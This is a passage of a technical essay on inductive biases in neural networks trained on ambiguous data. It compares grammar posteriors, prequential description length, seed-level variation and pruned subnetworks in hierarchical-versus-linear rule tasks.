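The prior's parameter of 0.5 is an arbitrary choice, so Ahuja and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 0.99. They also gave the number of symbols and the number of rules per symbol separate parameters, and tried 49 combinations. On the diverse data the context-free grammar always scored above the regular one, and on the small data it always scored below the one-state grammar.

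The grammars were written by hand, so the context-free grammar might have won only because the regular one was poorly written. To check this, Ahuja and colleagues used a search procedure that merges pairs of symbols when this raises the posterior. On the diverse data, merging raised the context-free grammar's log posterior slightly, from −1006 to −984, and the regular grammar's much more, from −1235 to −1051, which shrank the gap from 229 nats to 67. Most of the original lead therefore came from redundancy in the hand-written regular grammar, although a gap of 67 nats still makes the context-free grammar vastly more probable. (They write that the context-free grammar has the lower posterior here, but their figures show that it has the higher one.) After merging, the regular grammar also no longer fits the training data better than the context-free grammar, with a log-likelihood of −658 against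 −639.

On the small data, the merged context-free grammar scored −155, higher than the one-state grammar's −172. After merging, though, it allowed both sentences that fit only the linear rule and sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule, so its higher score doesn't support the hierarchical rule. A grammar that permits both kinds of sentence arguably matches the transformers' behaviour better than the one-state grammar, which permits any word order.

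A more serious difficulty is that the score counts each sentence type only once. Perfors and colleagues tried counting all 21,671 sentences in Adam's recordings instead, and the best regular grammar then scored about 10,000 nats above the best context-free one. Counting repetitions gives the likelihood more weight relative to the prior, which favours grammars that fit closely over simple ones. They then used a model in which speakers sometimes build a sentence from the grammar and sometimes repeat one from memory. With that model, a context-free grammar again scored higher, by about 300 nats. They argue that this supports counting types, and that many everyday sentences, such as "How's it going?", are probably stored whole.

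That argument is about human speakers, and it applies less clearly to a transformer, whose training loss counts every sentence it sees. In the experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, 50,000 sentences from 120 types make about 417 sentences per type. Among their hand-written grammars, the regular grammar's advantage in fit is 23 nats for each full set of types, so it would overtake the context-free grammar once each type had appeared about 11 times. The flat list would overtake both after about 95 appearances. An ideal learner that treated each training sentence as a fresh observation would therefore have memorised the list, which gives no probability to either test set, but the transformers generalised. Their behaviour matches the grammar scores only if one counts types, which Ahuja and colleagues chose to do so that the grammars would describe sentence structure without the frequencies of words.

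They call their result a correlation, and it is based on two training sets. Showing that the transformers' preference follows the posterior would require more training sets, with the balance between the grammars changed in small steps.

### Other explanations and later experiments

The two training sets differ in more than the number of types, because only the larger one has relative clauses. Later work by Qin and colleagues suggests that this could matter a great deal. They studied centre-embedded sentences, in which a relative clause comes between a subject and its verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here". In question formation, such sentences can occur only among the statements that the model has to copy, because turning them into questions would reveal the rule. When Qin and colleagues left them out, no model learned the hierarchical rule in any of 50 seeds, even with other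 statements to copy. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

Transformers showed a similar effect for verb agreement when trained to change past tense to present. In this task, centre-embedded sentences can themselves be ambiguous training examples if their nouns match in number. When these sentences made up 5% of the training data, most seeds scored below chance on test sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are here", where a prepositional phrase separates subject and verb. By the time the share reached 50%, most seeds succeeded on both the prepositional-phrase sentences and centre-embedded ones.

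The models trained on 120 types may therefore have learned the hierarchical rule mainly because their data had relative clauses on the subject. Variety seems to matter too, since Qin and colleagues found that training data with few distinct sentence structures led models to memorise individual patterns, while more varied data led them to adopt a general rule. Training on 120 types without any relative clauses would help separate the two influences. Yamaguchi and colleagues use this kind of control in their Wikipedia experiment, though for a different question. For each of four languages, they prepare two corpora of equal length that are intended to differ only in whether they include sentences that support the hierarchical rule.

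The relative-clause explanation could turn out to be a version of the simplicity explanation. Qin and colleagues argue that when clauses of varying length separate subjects from their verbs, a tree keeps track of which subject goes with which verb more efficiently than a rule about neighbouring words. The large regular grammar, with 63 rules against 38, illustrates the same point.

The wider dispute continues. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) describe the results for standard architectures as largely negative, with exceptions under special conditions. They count the 2024 result as an exception because training continued long after scores on ordinary test data had levelled off. This fairly describes the language models, which reached 100% on ambiguous test sentences much earlier than they began to generalise well. It does not explain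 why the other objectives failed on question formation after equally long training.

DuSell and Cotterell gave transformers and recurrent networks a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first and so suits nested phrases. The best results came from transformers with a stack that can track several possible analyses of a sentence at once. On question formation, they also checked whether the whole question followed the hierarchical rule, which is a stricter standard than checking the first word. One of their models averaged 32% on this measure, whereas earlier work had typically found 0%. First-word scores can therefore overstate how consistently a model's full output follows the rule. The all-verb check guards against a similar problem in simple agreement, but it examines only the verbs. Like Qin and colleagues, DuSell and Cotterell measured accuracy on sentences that fit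 the hierarchical rule. Neither group repeated the comparison of NLL on two opposing test sets, so the evidence from that comparison in verb agreement is still the 2024 experiment with its two pairs of grammars.

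## What is gained by measuring likelihood while the model keeps learning?

Ahuja and colleagues measured the NLL after training had finished, so the same fixed model scored every test sentence. Kharitonov and Chaabouni instead scored a few of the answers that a candidate rule dictates, retrained the network with those answers included, and repeated this with the next few until they had scored them all. The total NLL is the rule's description length for that learner, and they hypothesise that a learner is biased towards the rule with the shorter description length. Unlike a fixed model's NLL, this total also depends on how quickly the learner picks up each rule, but computing it takes many more training runs.

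### Sending the answers in blocks

The idea comes from data compression. Two people who share a model can transmit an outcome of probability p in −ln p nats, so outcomes the model predicts well take fewer nats to send. Suppose Alice has a list of inputs and the outputs a rule gives for them, while Bob has only the inputs. They have agreed on a network, its starting weights, the order of the inputs and the training procedure.

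1. Alice sends the outputs for the original training data, and both of them train a copy of the network on these examples.
2. Alice uses the trained network to encode the first block of held-out outputs, as the candidate rule gives them.
3. Bob decodes the block with his identical copy. Both then reset the network to its starting weights and retrain it on everything sent so far.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the outputs.

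Statisticians call this prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential". Alice never sends any weights, because Bob can reproduce each network himself. This matters for neural networks, whose weights can take up far more space than the data. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) encoded the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits this way in 4.1 kilobits. Guessing evenly among the ten digits would take 199 kilobits, and sending a million weights in a standard format would take 32,000 kilobits.

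In an experiment, nobody transmits anything, and the researcher only adds up the nats. For a candidate rule C and held-out inputs divided into blocks 1 to S,

L(C) = −Σₛ Σᵢ ln pₛ₋₁(C(xᵢ) | xᵢ)

The inner sum covers the inputs in block s, and pₛ₋₁ is the network trained on the original data and the first s − 1 blocks. The term for the original training data is the same under every candidate rule, so it cancels in the comparison.

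If Alice sends all the held-out outputs in one block, only p₀ appears in the formula. The description length is then the NLL of those outputs under the network trained on the ambiguous data alone, which is the ordinary held-out cross-entropy. Smaller blocks can give a different result. Take an invented case with ten held-out questions, on each of which rules A and B give different answers:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
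|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rule's answer after the ambiguous data | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability once the network has trained on one answer from that rule | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Cost of ten answers in one block | 5.1 nats | 9.2 nats |
| Cost of ten answers sent singly | 3.7 nats | 1.4 nats |

The trained network prefers A, but it needs only one example to learn B almost completely, so B has the shorter description length. These results are compatible because description length reflects both what the network does now and how easily it would learn each rule from more data. Reporting the code length of the first block separately shows the network's current preference on its own, because the network that encodes that block has been trained only on the ambiguous data.

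Kharitonov and Chaabouni connect their measure to Solomonoff's theory of induction, in which the best continuation of a sequence is the one with the simplest explanation. In their measure the learner determines what counts as simple, whereas the researchers who scored grammars for verb agreement chose the prior that rewarded simplicity.

### Four tasks and a hundred seeds

The experiments used four artificial tasks:

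| Task | Training examples | Candidate rules for new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | One: a string of a's gives equally many b's | Match the length of the input, or repeat the memorised output |
| Add or multiply | One: a string of a's gives twice as many b's | Double the length, add the training length, or repeat the memorised output |
| Hierarchical or linear | Four: a nine-letter string gives its middle letter | Output the middle letter, or output the fifth letter |
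| Compose or memorise | 40 symbols, each with its own output symbol, plus 6, 24 or 36 of them after the word "thrice", with the output tripled | Triple the output after "thrice", or ignore "thrice" |

Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained small LSTMs, transformers and convolutional networks (which process a few neighbouring tokens at a time). They tested LSTMs with and without attention, a mechanism that lets each output depend directly on any part of the input. They ran every setting with 100 seeds. They retrained the networks after each new answer, or after every four answers in the hierarchical task.

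The next table sets description length beside the share of seeds that followed a rule on every test input. It covers two of the tasks, with the hierarchical or composing rule first in each pair:

| Task and network | Share of perfect runs | Description length in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical or linear: LSTM | 0.05 / 0.00 | 31.04 / 61.84 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.30 / 0.00 | 26.32 / 57.20 |
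| Transformer | 0.69 / 0.00 | 4.84 / 35.04 |
| Convolutional network | 0.00 / 1.00 | 202.64 / 0.00 |
| Compose or memorise, 36 examples: LSTM | 0.00 / 0.00 | 42.65 / 38.55 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.00 / 0.00 | 62.34 / 70.92 |
| Transformer | 0.00 / 0.82 | 147.83 / 6.36 |
| Convolutional network | 0.75 / 0.00 | 1.44 / 49.92 |

The two measures agree wherever one rule clearly dominates. They differ most for LSTMs, because a run that gets one test input wrong counts as following no rule at all. (For the hierarchical task, the paper's text gives the transformer's 4.84 nats as 1.21, exactly a quarter, and an appendix divides all the scores by four. This doesn't affect the ranking.)

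Voita and Titov (2020) found a similar contrast in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They trained classifiers to read labels from the lowest layer of a language model. The classifiers were more accurate on labels assigned to words at random (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). But the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit and the parts of speech took 173, because the classifiers needed more data to learn labels that had no pattern.

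Average description length can also mislead. When the training string in the counting task had 40 letters, 100% of the LSTMs without attention and 99% of those with it counted perfectly. Their mean description lengths for counting were 0.01 and 7.84 nats, which Kharitonov and Chaabouni interpret as a stronger bias toward counting in the LSTMs without attention. But a mean of 7.84 over 100 seeds could come from one run at 784 nats and 99 near zero, so readers need the scores of individual runs here too.

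The preferences mostly stayed the same when the networks were changed. Among 136 settings with different numbers of layers and different layer sizes, only three reversed a preference. A transformer variant with a design similar to that of language models had the same preferences as the standard one. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had more influence. Without it, the LSTMs no longer had a significant preference in the hierarchical task. Kharitonov and Chaabouni believe this explains why McCoy, Frank and Linzen, who used little dropout, found a linear preference in recurrent networks.

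### A preference for composition without composing

The largest experiment used SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. The training data contained "jump" only on its own, while other verbs also appeared in longer commands. When tested on longer commands with "jump", LSTMs and transformers almost never produced either the correct sequence or the single memorised action, and accuracy rounded to 0.00 for both. Yet the transformer's description length was 7,300 nats for the correct sequences and 23,700 for the memorised action.

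Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that the failure on SCAN doesn't come from a preference for memorising. That is a reasonable reading of the ranking, but the ranking gives little evidence of what the transformer would do without examples of the rule being tested. They sent the 7,706 test commands in blocks of 1,024, so networks that had already trained on at least 1,024 answers from that rule scored seven of the eight blocks. Much of the difference may arise because composition is easier to learn from examples, and only the first block measures what the network had learned without them.

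### An undecided case

With 36 examples of "thrice", the LSTM without attention showed no clear preference between composing and memorising. No run followed either rule perfectly, and the description lengths of 42.65 and 38.55 nats did not differ significantly. With 6 or 24 examples, it clearly preferred memorising.

The near-tie is not neutral between the two rules, because their answers differ in length. A composed answer has three symbols and a memorised one has one, each followed by an end marker. A network that gave all 41 possible tokens equal probability would need 59.4 nats for the four composed test answers and 29.7 for the memorised ones. The LSTM did better than this uniform guess on the composed answers and worse on the memorised ones. It may have learned that "thrice" calls for a longer output without learning which symbols belong in it.

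The result also depended on the size of the network. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni represented each symbol by 64 numbers instead of 16, 95% of runs composed perfectly, and the description lengths were 0.11 nats for composing and 31.44 for memorising.

### A third rule

In *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Wilson and Frank (2023) returned to two of the tasks with more candidate rules. In the hierarchical task, the four training strings are aaaaaaaaa, aaaabaaaa and the same two with the letters swapped. The right output for each is also the rarest letter in the string, so a network could learn to count letters and ignore their positions.

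The original test strings were longer or shorter versions of the training strings, such as aabaa. They could not distinguish the middle-letter rule from the rarest-letter rule, because the middle letter is also the rarest in all of them. Wilson and Frank moved the odd letter to other positions. In abaaa, the middle and fifth letters are both a, while the rarest is b. No single string can separate all three rules when there are only two possible outputs, so the test has to combine different kinds of string.

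On this test, 79% of the transformers followed the counting rule perfectly and none followed the hierarchical rule. The convolutional networks still favoured the linear rule, with 84% of runs following it perfectly. No LSTM run followed any rule perfectly, but where the hierarchical and linear rules disagreed, the LSTMs gave the hierarchical answer more often, as description length had indicated.

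Wilson and Frank then gave the networks more varied training data, using strings of different lengths from a small phrase-structure grammar. Some versions included brackets to mark the structure. Every transformer counted perfectly in the simplest version, compared with 18% in one version with brackets. No transformer followed the hierarchical rule perfectly in any version.

The original numbers remain correct as a comparison of two sets of outputs. The transformer assigned much higher likelihood to the middle letters of those test strings than to the fifth letters. However, the counting rule also outputs the middle letters on those strings, so its description length there is also 4.84 nats. The test therefore did not justify calling the result a hierarchical bias. The first-noun shortcut in verb agreement creates the same problem, and retraining does not remove it.

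### A shrinking test set and 22 kinds of answer

Wilson and Frank also found a confound in the composition task. Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested each network on whichever of the 40 symbols had not appeared with "thrice" in training, so the test shrank from 34 items with 6 training examples to 4 items with 36. Perfect agreement is much more likely on a short test. A network that composes correctly 90% of the time, independently on each item, has a 66% chance of getting all 4 items right and a 3% chance of getting all 34 right.

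The description lengths have the same problem when compared across different amounts of training data, because they are sums over the test items. For the LSTM without attention, the description length for composition falls from 656.93 nats with 6 training examples to 42.65 with 36. Per test item, it falls only from about 19 nats to 11, while the description length for memorisation rises from about 5 to 10. This doesn't affect the ranking of the two rules for a given amount of training data, since both are measured on the same items.

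The new version used 100 symbols and tested every network on the same items. Perfect agreement almost disappeared. Only three networks, all convolutional, gave the same kind of answer throughout, and only one of these composed in the original sense.

Wilson and Frank sorted the outputs into 22 patterns by which symbols were correct and which were repeated. With 36 examples, the LSTMs most often produced either the correct symbol followed by one wrong symbol twice, or one wrong symbol three times. They gave answers of the right length more often than they followed either of the original rules, which fits the view that the undecided case is partial learning. Transformers gave the memorised answer about as often as they produced one wrong symbol three times.

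A comparison of likelihoods, with or without retraining, ranks only the rules that researchers include. Similarly, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that description length always produces some ordering, even when there is too little data to solve the task. They propose setting in advance the loss that counts as success. For rival rules, a useful minimum is that the winner should predict the outputs better than blind guessing. Even then, a third rule could produce the same outputs, and only new test items can rule it out.

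### Description length as a prediction

Kharitonov and Chaabouni validated their measure mainly by its agreement with perfect runs. A more demanding test is whether the measured difficulty of learning a rule predicts what a separately trained network will do. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, using images of handwritten digits. The networks had to tell whether a digit was less or greater than 5, and could use its shape, its colour or a watermark at the edge of the image.

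For each feature, Marty and colleagues made training data in which only that feature was informative. They trained networks on growing amounts of it and added up the loss in excess of the final loss, which estimates how many nats it takes to learn the feature. The predicted cost of relying on a feature with N training images is then

cost = nats to learn the feature + N × average loss when using it

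Suppose, to use invented numbers, that colour takes 100 nats to learn and leaves a loss of 0.5 nats per image, while shape takes 1,000 nats and leaves 0.2. Colour has the lower total up to 3,000 images, and shape has the lower total beyond that. Marty and colleagues compared switching points predicted this way with the dataset sizes at which ordinary networks began to rely more on the other feature. The correlation across their experiments was 0.976.

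This is good evidence that how easily a solution can be learned influences whether a network adopts it, at least for image features. However, each candidate used a separate set of features, whereas the real networks combined the sets and shifted gradually from one to the other. The setting also differs from strictly ambiguous data, where every candidate rule fits the training examples equally well. The second term is then the same for every rule, so the formula predicts that the network will adopt the rule that is easiest to learn, however many examples there are.

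Other recent studies use prequential coding to answer different questions. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the amount by which the code length exceeds the final network's training loss has a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error in image classifiers. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a similar quantity for telling whether further training brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one.

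Measuring likelihood during learning would have an obvious application in research on which human languages neural networks learn easily. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compares real languages with altered versions that break the patterns of human language, and concludes that language models lack the human biases. The paper says this conclusion depends on perplexity being a good proxy for ease of learning. Description length would measure ease of learning more directly.

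### The price of retraining

Sending 20 held-out answers one at a time takes 19 extra training runs for each rule. For two rules and 100 seeds, that comes to 3,900 runs instead of 100. This is feasible for one-layer networks with a handful of examples, but not for a large language model.

Bigger blocks reduce the amount of retraining. Voita and Titov roughly doubled the amount of data at each step, and Marty and colleagues also used exponentially growing blocks, since loss tends to change most while there is little data. If the first block has ten answers and the total doubles each time, 11 blocks cover 10,000 answers, and each rule needs ten retrainings.

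One variant saves compute by not restarting training. Donoway and colleagues add up the loss on each new batch just before the network trains on it, during a single pass through the data. The total depends on the learning rate and the order of the examples, so a comparison of two rules has to use the same learning rate and order for each. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same kind of loss curve to estimate how much a model has learned, but describes the estimate as not rigorous.

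The length of the test can also change the ranking. Whitney and colleagues describe held-out loss as one point on the curve of loss against data, and description length as the area under the curve up to a chosen amount of data. Two such curves can cross, so which has the smaller area can depend on the amount chosen. In the invented example with ten questions, the rule with the shorter description length changes from A to B when Alice sends three answers instead of two. Early losses can also make up much of the total. Blier and Ollivier trained an image classifier that beat blind guessing after 1,000 examples, but its cumulative loss didn't fall below that of guessing until 5,000.

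Retraining is a poor way to find out which rule a finished model follows. It changes the model under study, and scoring matched pairs once gives the answer with far less computation. Retraining is worthwhile when the question is about the learner, the networks are small, and the trained networks follow no candidate rule closely enough for accuracy to separate the candidates. The LSTMs in the hierarchical task met all three conditions. Even there, extra effort is best directed first at adding candidate rules and test items that separate them, since Wilson and Frank overturned the transformer result that way without calculating any description lengths.

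## What does it mean when both test sets score the same?

Equal average NLL on two rule-specific test sets means only that the differences between them cancel out. A model with no preference on any sentence gives this result, but so can a model with a strong preference on every sentence. When transformers trained on 12 sentence types gave the hierarchical and linear sets about the same NLL, the averages alone left at least six explanations open, and several could hold at once:

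| Possible cause of equal scores | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| A real preference, offset by unequal entropies | A gap on matched pairs |
| No preference on any item | Gaps near zero on every item |
| One rule on some items and the other on the rest | Large item-level gaps in both directions |
| Different rules in different seeds | Separate results for each run |
| A third rule | Gaps that follow some other feature of the sentences |
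| Memorised sentence types | Low NLL on in-distribution data, high NLL at the deciding token on both test sets |

### A preference hidden by the test sets

Suppose the hierarchical set samples evenly from 200 possible sentences and the linear set from 100. A model gives two thirds of its probability to the hierarchical sentences and one third to the linear ones, spread evenly within each group. Every sentence then has a probability of 1/300, so both sets have an average negative log-likelihood of 5.70 nats per sentence. The scores are equal even though the model favours the hierarchical rule two to one, because the hierarchical set has twice as many possible sentences.

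On matched pairs, a two-to-one preference would appear as a gap of 0.69 nats. If it held on every item, contrastive accuracy would be 100%. The models trained on 12 types scored near 50%, so a hidden preference of this kind probably doesn't explain their equal NLLs.

### Identical averages from different models

Averages can mislead even on matched pairs. In this invented example, two models each score two items, and only the verb counts:

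| Model | Item 1: hierarchical / linear verb | Item 2: hierarchical / linear verb | Mean NLL, hierarchical set | Mean NLL, linear set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Divided | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The undecided model gives its remaining 0.4 to other words. The averages match exactly because the mean of ln 0.9 and ln 0.1 is ln 0.3. The gaps on individual items distinguish the models, since they are zero for the undecided model and 2.20 and −2.20 nats for the divided one.

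Two training runs can produce the same averages. If one run gives the hierarchical verb a probability of 0.9 and the linear verb 0.1 on both items, and the other run does the reverse, the mean over the runs is again 1.20 on each set. Averaging each item's gap over the two runs would give zero for every item, which would make the runs look undecided. It is therefore safer to look at the items within each run before combining runs.

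### Familiar and unfamiliar sentence types

A real model's behaviour can differ in this way between sentence types. In one experiment on question formation, Qin and colleagues gave all the copied statements the same structure, with a relative clause between the subject and its verb. They then sorted the test sentences by how many edits it would take to turn their syntax trees into the tree for that structure. The models followed the hierarchical rule on sentences with the same or a similar structure. On the most distant structures, their accuracy fell to about 25%, which is chance with four auxiliaries to choose from. An average over the whole test set would have looked like a half-learned rule. When the copied statements had five structures instead of one, accuracy no longer depended on the distance.

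Failing to learn the hierarchical rule also doesn't mean that a model has learned the linear one. Qin and colleagues found that models whose copied statements included no centre-embedded sentences scored close to 25% on the hierarchical test, so they followed neither rule. When 1% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models consistently scored 0%, as a model following the linear rule would. The addition made the data varied enough for the models to adopt a general rule, in this case the linear one.

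The absolute level of NLL helps identify memorisation. If a model gave the four auxiliaries equal probability at the first word of every test question, its NLL at that word would be 1.39 nats on both test sets, but close to zero on the ambiguous questions it had mastered. This comparison should use the NLL of the deciding token, because a model trained only on ambiguous agreement data may give "yaks" a low probability after "my zebra by the", whichever rule it uses for the verb.

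### A rule that nobody listed

A model that always chose the plural verb would score 50% on a balanced agreement test and have the same average NLL on both sides of the matched pairs. Within individual pairs, the NLL gap would favour the linear verb after singular subjects and the hierarchical verb after plural ones, so sorting the pairs by subject number would reveal that the model always chooses the plural.

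Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a similar case by looking at individual items. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while every unacceptable string broke both rules. A model could therefore learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting. The test strings had equal numbers but bad nesting, so a model that counted brackets would accept them all and score 0%, while one that checked nesting would reject them all and score 100%.

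Eighteen models that scored about 55% gave nearly identical answers on individual strings. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the others. About 55% of the test strings began with a closing bracket. Guessing could produce a similar score, but independent guesses would not have agreed so closely. Comparing the answers of different runs item by item is therefore a good way to distinguish an unknown rule from guessing.

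The first-bracket rule wasn't strictly a candidate, because it gets half of the unacceptable training strings wrong. All 18 models classified ordinary held-out strings with at least 99% accuracy, so they must have used this rule only on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training. It persisted only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, a technique that shrinks a network's weights as it learns. A search limited to rules that fit the training data would have missed it. The score alone wouldn't have identified it either, since some deeper models had similar accuracies at some points during training without following it.

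### Runs that learn different rules

Models that differ only in their random seed can score almost the same on ordinary test data but very differently on new kinds of input. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out data. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

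Averaging over seeds can make runs that each apply one rule consistently look like a set of similar, half-trained models. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds of each model size on question formation. The three-layer models clustered around 70% on the hierarchical test, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer runs had scored 100% and the rest 0%, both sizes would have had the same mean, even though each six-layer model applied one rule and the three-layer models applied neither consistently. The six-layer runs also formed separate groups in NLL. In their experiments on exam questions, low-scoring models sometimes formed groups in NLL that were not visible in accuracy, so it is worth plotting both for each run.

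Runs can diverge even when they start from the same weights, because the seed usually also sets the order of the training examples. Li and colleagues found that changing only the starting weights or only the data order could shift a model's accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six runs of a speech-recognition model that started from the same weights. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection.

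Different seeds do not always produce such large differences. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports 50 pretraining runs of language models of several sizes, and benchmark accuracy was generally consistent between models of the same size trained with different seeds. The only two outliers had sudden spikes in training loss. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the predictions of different seeds diverge during training. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. This suggests that results from small transformers may exaggerate how much seeds matter at larger scales. However, ordinary text and benchmarks are also a weaker test of seed differences than data chosen to fit two rules.

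Grammar tests in *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) also gave stable results over three seeds, with a median disagreement of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, that scale is designed to compress differences at or below chance. By its formula, one seed at 0% and another at 50% differ by only 0.07, so the scale would barely show a split between runs that follow a linear rule and runs with no preference.

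The models trained on 12 types are unlikely to have split by seed, with some following one rule completely and the rest following the other. Ahuja and colleagues averaged five runs, so such a split could have produced a mean accuracy of 40% or 60%, but nothing closer to 50%.

A single run can also score in the middle because it is still changing. Qin and colleagues found that the more a run's hierarchical accuracy swung during training, the less consistently the run applied either rule at the end. On the original question data, every run's hierarchical accuracy fell to 0% around the time its training loss levelled off, and only later did the run begin to form some questions hierarchically. A run that ends near 100% must therefore pass through the middle.

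### Two rules inside one network

Middling scores can also come from a network that contains both rules, like the partly trained question-formation model that Ahuja and colleagues pruned by switching off some of its 48 attention heads. To choose the heads, they attached an adjustable gate to each head, froze the model's weights and trained only the gates, with a penalty for keeping gates open. By the end, each gate was fully open or fully closed. They pruned the model in three ways:

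| Aim of the pruning | Accuracy on the hierarchical test |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 30% |
| Fit the ambiguous training data | 23% |
| Fit 100 examples that follow only the hierarchical rule | 100% |
| Fit the ambiguous data but get 100 hierarchical examples wrong | 0% |

The networks that scored 100% and 0% followed the hierarchical and linear rules completely, respectively. Analysing the whole model's outputs alone could not have revealed this.

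Ahuja and colleagues repeated the pruning throughout training. They could find a linear subnetwork from about 6,000 steps and a hierarchical one from about 9,000. At 9,000 steps, the whole model still scored only 5% on the hierarchical test. They could still find both subnetworks for most of the rest of training, even as the whole model moved towards the hierarchical rule. They got similar results for tense changing and simple agreement.

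To test whether both rules persisted in the model because the training data was ambiguous, they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones. The whole model then generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and pruning no longer found a subnetwork that followed the linear rule. A search over 128 pruning settings never got the hierarchical score below 25%, which is chance. When they instead added 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule, the whole model settled at a hierarchical score of 0%, and pruning could not find a subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and also handled the ambiguous questions.

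These failures are good evidence that pruning doesn't create whichever rule the researcher wants. Pruning also failed on networks with random weights, but that is a weaker control because those networks have learned nothing about the task.

Pruning doesn't explain every middling score. Models with one head per layer averaged about 70% on the hierarchical test, yet pruning did not reliably find either rule in them. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) reports that in versions of BERT trained for particular language tasks, none of the small parts generalised as well as the whole model. The smallest part able to match the whole model grew as generalisation improved, whereas it should have shrunk if a compact general rule had replaced a larger set of shortcuts.

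Switching off heads can also change a model's accuracy on new inputs in unexpected ways. When Li and colleagues made every head in their bracket models spread its attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed substantially, and in some models it rose. A pruned network may therefore follow a rule partly because pruning removed heads that interfered with that rule.

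### When the answer is neither

An experiment in abstract algebra shows how often networks can fit ambiguous data without learning any of the candidate rules. A group operation combines two elements of a set to give a third, as adding hours on a clock face does, and a table can list all its results. The researchers took two operations on the same 24 elements, with tables that match in at least half of their entries. They trained 10,000 small networks on only the matching entries, so either complete table was a possible generalisation.

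About 93% of the networks learned neither table, 6.5% learned the first, and 0.5% learned the second. The first table was learned 13 times as often as the second, but this apparent strong preference describes only the 7% of networks that learned either one. The other networks' answers to the disputed entries varied widely and were generally not a mixture of the two tables, so these networks were not simply undecided between them.

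They hadn't necessarily just memorised individual entries either. In a related experiment, networks trained on 60% of the agreed entries always got the other agreed entries right, even when they followed neither table elsewhere. Networks that had learned a table stopped changing their answers, while many of the others kept changing theirs late in training. But some that had learned neither table were just as stable, so stability didn't show that a network had learned one.

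Comparing only the two rules' scores would assign every one of these networks to a rule unless the scores tied exactly. Requiring the better rule to also beat blind guessing, which scores 3.18 nats per entry with 24 possible answers, prevents this. If neither table's answers score clearly below that on the disputed entries, the result should be "neither", even if one table has a lower NLL than the other.

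## Why can models with the same likelihood follow different rules?

Two language models can give the same probability to every text their training source could produce and still respond differently to prompts that source would never produce. More held-out data from the source can't distinguish them. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to large language models and argued that some of the models' most useful abilities, such as learning from examples in a prompt, don't follow from low test loss and need a separate explanation.

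### Prompts the source never produces

Their main example is a source of strings in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's, such as ab or aaabbb. These strings are defined by two rules. The first is that the numbers of a's and b's match, and the second is that no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no string from the source begins with it. A completion can still satisfy the first rule, since adding "bb" gives three of each letter.

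Let q be the source and p the model, and let q(c) be the probability that a string from the source begins with the letters c. The mean NLL on strings from the source is

mean NLL = −Σ q(c) Σ q(t | c) ln p(t | c)

The outer sum covers every possible opening c, and the inner sum covers every token t that could come next, including the end marker. For "abaa", q(c) is zero, so this opening drops out of the sum and the model can assign any probabilities to the next token without changing its loss. These probabilities don't affect the KL divergence from the source to the model either, since it differs from the loss only by the entropy of the source.

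The same gap appears if one multiplies out the probability of a whole string:

p(abaabb) = p(a) × p(b | a) × p(a | ab) × p(a | aba) × …

A perfect model gives p(a | ab) = 0, because the string has to end after "ab". Any string that starts with "aba" therefore has probability zero, whatever the later factors are. But someone who prompts the model with "abaa" skips the zero factor and sees how the model continues.

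Perfect loss determines how a model completes "aa" or "aaab", but not how it completes "abaa". One model with perfect loss might add "bb" and stop, while another might stop at once or keep writing a's. The loss doesn't determine whether the final counts match, whether more a's follow b's, how long the completion is, or anything else that depends only on prompts like "abaa".

The ambiguous data for question formation have the same kind of gap, so the loss doesn't depend on which auxiliary a model would move when the subject has a relative clause. Li and colleagues trained 79 small language models to perfect accuracy on such data, and the models still split into a linear group and a hierarchical one.

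### Equal loss, different completions

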